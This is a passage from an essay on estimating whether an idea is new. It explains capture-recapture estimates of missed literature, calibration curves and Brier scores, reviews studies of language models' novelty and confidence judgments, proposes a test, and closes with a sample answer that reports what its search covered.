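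Known papers provide an independent test of a search only if they did not influence its queries. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), another review, reports that its search found 145 of 146 known studies, but adds that this is not an independent estimate because the reviewers developed the search terms using known studies that an earlier search had missed. They also rechecked 50 random unselected records and found no eligible studies. But even if nearly 6% of the unselected records were eligible, a sample of 50 would contain none about one time in twenty. In a pool of 1,000 records, 6% would be 60 missed studies.

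Reference lists also have gaps. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) compares them with automated search results and attributes part of the difference to researchers' tendency to cite people close to them in the co-authorship network. A search can match such a list well and still miss work by more distant researchers, where an unnoticed predecessor would probably be.

### Estimating what two searches missed

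Comparing two separate searches can give an estimate of what both missed. This method is called capture-recapture. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later catches more. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

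Suppose one search finds 8 relevant documents and another finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second search found half of the first one's documents (4 of 8), so it presumably finds about half of everything. Since it found 6, there should be about 12 in total:

total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = (8 × 6) / 4 = 12.

The two searches found 10 different documents between them, which leaves 2 unseen. If a defeating document is as easy to find as the other relevant ones, r for the two searches together is 10/12, or 83%. With a base rate of 50%, the chance that the idea is old is then 14%.

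With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp derive a corrected formula for two searchers who each look for everything:

unseen ≈ (8 − 4 + 1) × (6 − 4 + 1) / 4 = 3.75,

with a standard deviation of about 4.4. There may be no unseen documents, or there may be eight. Using 3.75 instead of 2 lowers r to 73% and raises the chance that the idea is old to 21%.

Medical researchers use the method to check systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, looked for clinical trials published in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* between January 1984 and October 1994. They searched the Medline database and, separately, went through the journal by hand. Together the two searches found 158 articles, 115 of them in both,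 and they estimated that both searches had missed another 2 (between 0 and 6). The hand search missed articles through human error, while the Medline search missed them because of poor indexing or incomplete abstracts. These different causes made the two searches less likely to miss the same articles.

Later reviews have produced similar estimates. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* describes a surgical review that included 40 articles and had probably missed about 3. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* used four medical databases to test whether reviewers can use such estimates to decide when to stop searching, and patent examiners could use a similar rule.

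*Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias* points out that the method works badly when the searches share few documents. If the two searches for the idea had shared only one document instead of four, the simple formula would give a total of 48 documents, 35 of them unseen. That 35 would be unreliable, but such a small overlap does suggest that neither search was close to complete.

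How complete a search must be depends on what it is for. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* notes that a recall of 70% or less seems to be good enough in legal work, while medical reviews need much more. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends that reviewers who stop early state how confident they are that they reached their target recall, because they can't know the true recall without reading everything. Missing a document matters more when checking novelty than in most reviewing. A medical review that misses one trial in twenty will often reach the same conclusion, but one missed document can be enough to show that an idea has already been done.

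### Documents that both searches miss

Capture-recapture assumes that every document is equally easy to find and that finding a document in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. If either assumption is wrong, the estimate is usually too low. Suppose that, besides the 12 documents in the example, there are 8 in Japanese gardening magazines that neither search covered. The two searches would still find 8 and 6 documents, with 4 in common, so the estimate would be 12. But the true total would be 20, so r would be 50% instead of 83%, and the chance that the idea is old would be 33% instead of 14%.

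Running the searches independently doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy documents and a 10% chance of finding each of 10 hard ones. On average, each search finds 10 documents, and the two searches share about 8. The formula then estimates a total of about 12 documents, which implies that the searches found nearly all of them, when they actually missed about 8 of the 20. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most dramatically in this situation.

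If two runs of the same language model send similar queries to the same search engine and return the same 8 documents, the simple formula estimates that nothing is missing, even though both runs may have missed the same documents. A second search is more useful if it uses a different database, another language or the citations in the closest papers, or if a specialist from a neighbouring field does it. Webster and Kemp argue that an estimate is still better than none, as long as people treat it as a minimum for the number of missed documents.

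### Checking stated probabilities

A model could also skip these calculations and state a probability that the idea is new. To check such estimates, researchers need many of them, along with the right answers. They group the estimates by probability, for example all those near 80%, and work out how often the ideas in each group were new. Plotting the stated probability against the actual share gives a calibration curve, which is a straight diagonal line for a perfectly calibrated judge.

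A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 80 of 100 ideas are new, a judge that answers "80%" every time is calibrated but can't tell any idea from another. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the idea is new and 0 if it is old. Lower is better, and a judge that is always certain and always right scores 0.

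| Judge | Says of 80 ideas, 76 of them new | Says of 20 ideas, 4 of them new | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Calibrated and informative | 95% | 20% | 0.070 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 20% | 0.071 |

The Brier score clearly separates the first two judges but barely separates the second from the third. The difference between the last two matters a lot to someone deciding whether to spend a year on an idea, because the overconfident judge puts the risk that it has already been done at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 20. The calibration curve shows this error, so testers should report both the curve and the Brier score.

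### What tests of models have found

No published study seems to have tested whether the probabilities language models give that an idea is new are calibrated. This is based on two queries of one preprint archive, which found nothing, so a study could easily exist in a journal or use different terms.

The closest work, *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026), had six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI score the novelty of the test ideas from *Is this Idea Novel?*. The models again answered mostly 3 or 4 out of 5. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had a macro-F1 of 17.1 out of 100, slightly below random guessing. Yet its explanations covered 80% of the old elements that reviewers had pointed out and 69% of the new ones. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models recognise more about an idea's novelty than their scores show, and that they tend to choose safe scores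 near the middle of the scale.

Their remedy has three steps:

1. **Think.** The model reasons about the idea using descriptions of the five novelty levels, without seeing any numbers.
2. **Probe.** When the reasoning ends, a program reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model has computed internally at that point. A simple statistical classifier, trained on ideas with known human scores, uses these numbers to predict the novelty level.
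3. **Respond.** The program adds the description of the predicted level to the model's text, and the model then writes its justification.

Schopf and colleagues tried this on nine open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can read. Macro-F1 was on average 22.3% higher, in relative terms, than with the best competing method, but the scores were still only 20.0 to 25.2, compared with 18.5 for random guessing. The three Qwen models still identified none of the ideas that reviewers rated "not novel".

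The results also support the explanation only modestly. When Schopf and colleagues probed the models at the start of their reasoning, macro-F1 averaged 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the end. The classifier therefore reached most of its performance before the model had done any reasoning. Part of that performance may come from learning how reviewers' scores are distributed, information that a model answering a plain prompt lacks.

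The method could be more useful for estimating probabilities than for choosing scores. A classifier of this kind normally produces a probability for each level, and researchers could compare those probabilities with the outcomes. The method wouldn't work on commercial models whose makers keep the internal numbers private.

There is more evidence on factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a 6,000-question test called AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines to answer 20, its rate is 50%.

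Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while the newer GPT-6 Astra still guessed on 51%.

Models can differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer when they can't recall a fact. But their guessing rates on short factual questions may tell us little about how they judge novelty. Failing to recall a date gives a model an obvious reason to decline, whereas failing to recall an earlier paper may lead it to answer that nobody has tried the idea.

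Web search may also affect how sure models sound. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 factual questions with and without web search. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73% to 87%, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. Kale found the same pattern in all four models and attributes it to overconfidence. Overconfidence can't fully explain Sonnet's 21-point gap, because a model that is right 87% of the time can be overconfident by at most 13 points on average, even if it always claims to be certain. The study is therefore weak evidence of how search affects confidence.

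Poor calibration can be corrected if enough right answers are available. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly without looking anything up. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 62 percentage points. The paper then used questions with known answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual success rate. Applying this curve to the model's later statements reduced the gap to 3 points. The same correction should be possible for novelty, but someone would first have to collect several hundred ideas already known to be either new or done before.

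### A test of novelty probabilities

Such a collection would also make a direct test possible, which could work as follows:

1. Collect about 600 ideas from several fields, some written by people and some by models. Fix the wording and date of each one before anyone searches, so that later publications don't count.
2. Add 200 ideas that are certainly old. The testers would take them from real but obscure places, such as a remark in a 1961 paper or a figure on page 14 of an article about something else. These ideas measure how often the model misses a document that definitely exists.
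3. Ask the model for the probability that a single earlier document discloses the whole idea, once before it searches and once after. Repeat the question in several wordings, because rewording can reverse a novelty verdict, and keep the search logs.
4. Have two teams of specialists search again for all 600 ideas, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. They should use different databases and languages.
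5. Draw separate calibration curves for the planted and the natural ideas, and compare the Brier score with that of a judge that always states the base rate.

*Issues in the use of a plant capture method* describes how the US Census Bureau used planted cases to test its 1990 count of people living on the streets. Observers waited unobtrusively at some sites, and researchers used their reports to estimate how many people the census takers had missed. Planted cases may be easier to find than real ones, however, because observers wait where census takers are due to come, while people sleeping rough may be hiding. ClaimNov's results were also better on planted copies than on natural repetitions, so the test needs both kinds.

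The specialists must search for every idea, including those that the model called old. If they checked only the ideas it called new, they would never discover which new ideas it had wrongly called old. The teams can then use capture-recapture to estimate how many old ideas they both missed. If one team finds that 120 of the 600 ideas are old, the other finds 96, and 72 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 160 old ideas. Together the teams have found 144, so they have missed an estimated 16.

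Those missing 16 would make the model look better than it is. Suppose 10% of the ideas in some group are old, but the specialists identify only 8% as old. A model that gave each idea a 92% chance of being new would then seem perfectly calibrated, although it was overconfident. Testers should therefore publish the list and correct the results when people report more predecessors, as Bloom does on his site for the Erdős problems.

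A test of 600 ideas would be large enough to be useful. If the model gave 200 of them a 95% chance of being new, the margin of error for that group would be about three percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a model that is right about 95% of such ideas from one that is right about 85%.

### An answer that reports what the search covered

Until someone runs such a test, a novelty judge can at least show how it arrived at its probability. For the self-watering plant pot, a good answer to "Has this been done?" might read:

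> I found no single document from before 10 March 2025 that describes a pot with a reservoir, a cotton wick, a float and a copper strip in the reservoir. The closest is a 1987 patent that describes everything except the strip. A 2009 article recommends a copper strip for rain barrels, so the combination may be obvious, but that is a separate question. I ran two searches on 2 June 2026, one of English and French patents and one of English-language gardening magazines and catalogues. The queries are attached. The searches found 8 and 6 relevant documents, with 4 in common, so I have probably missed at least two. I searched nothing in Japanese or German. Before searching, I would have guessed a 50% chance that someone had already described this pot. I now put it at about 25%. A search of Japanese patents would do most to change that estimate.

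The 25% is partly a judgment. The simple capture-recapture estimate is 14% and the corrected one is 21%, but both assume the two searches share no blind spot. If 8 more documents exist in languages neither search covered, the figure is 33%.

A reader who knows the trade can improve on this answer by starting from a better estimate. Someone who has seen dozens of self-watering pots might put the chance that the idea has already been done at 80% before searching, instead of 50%. The same searches would then lower that chance to about 57%, and it would be sensible to look at the Japanese patents before paying a lawyer.
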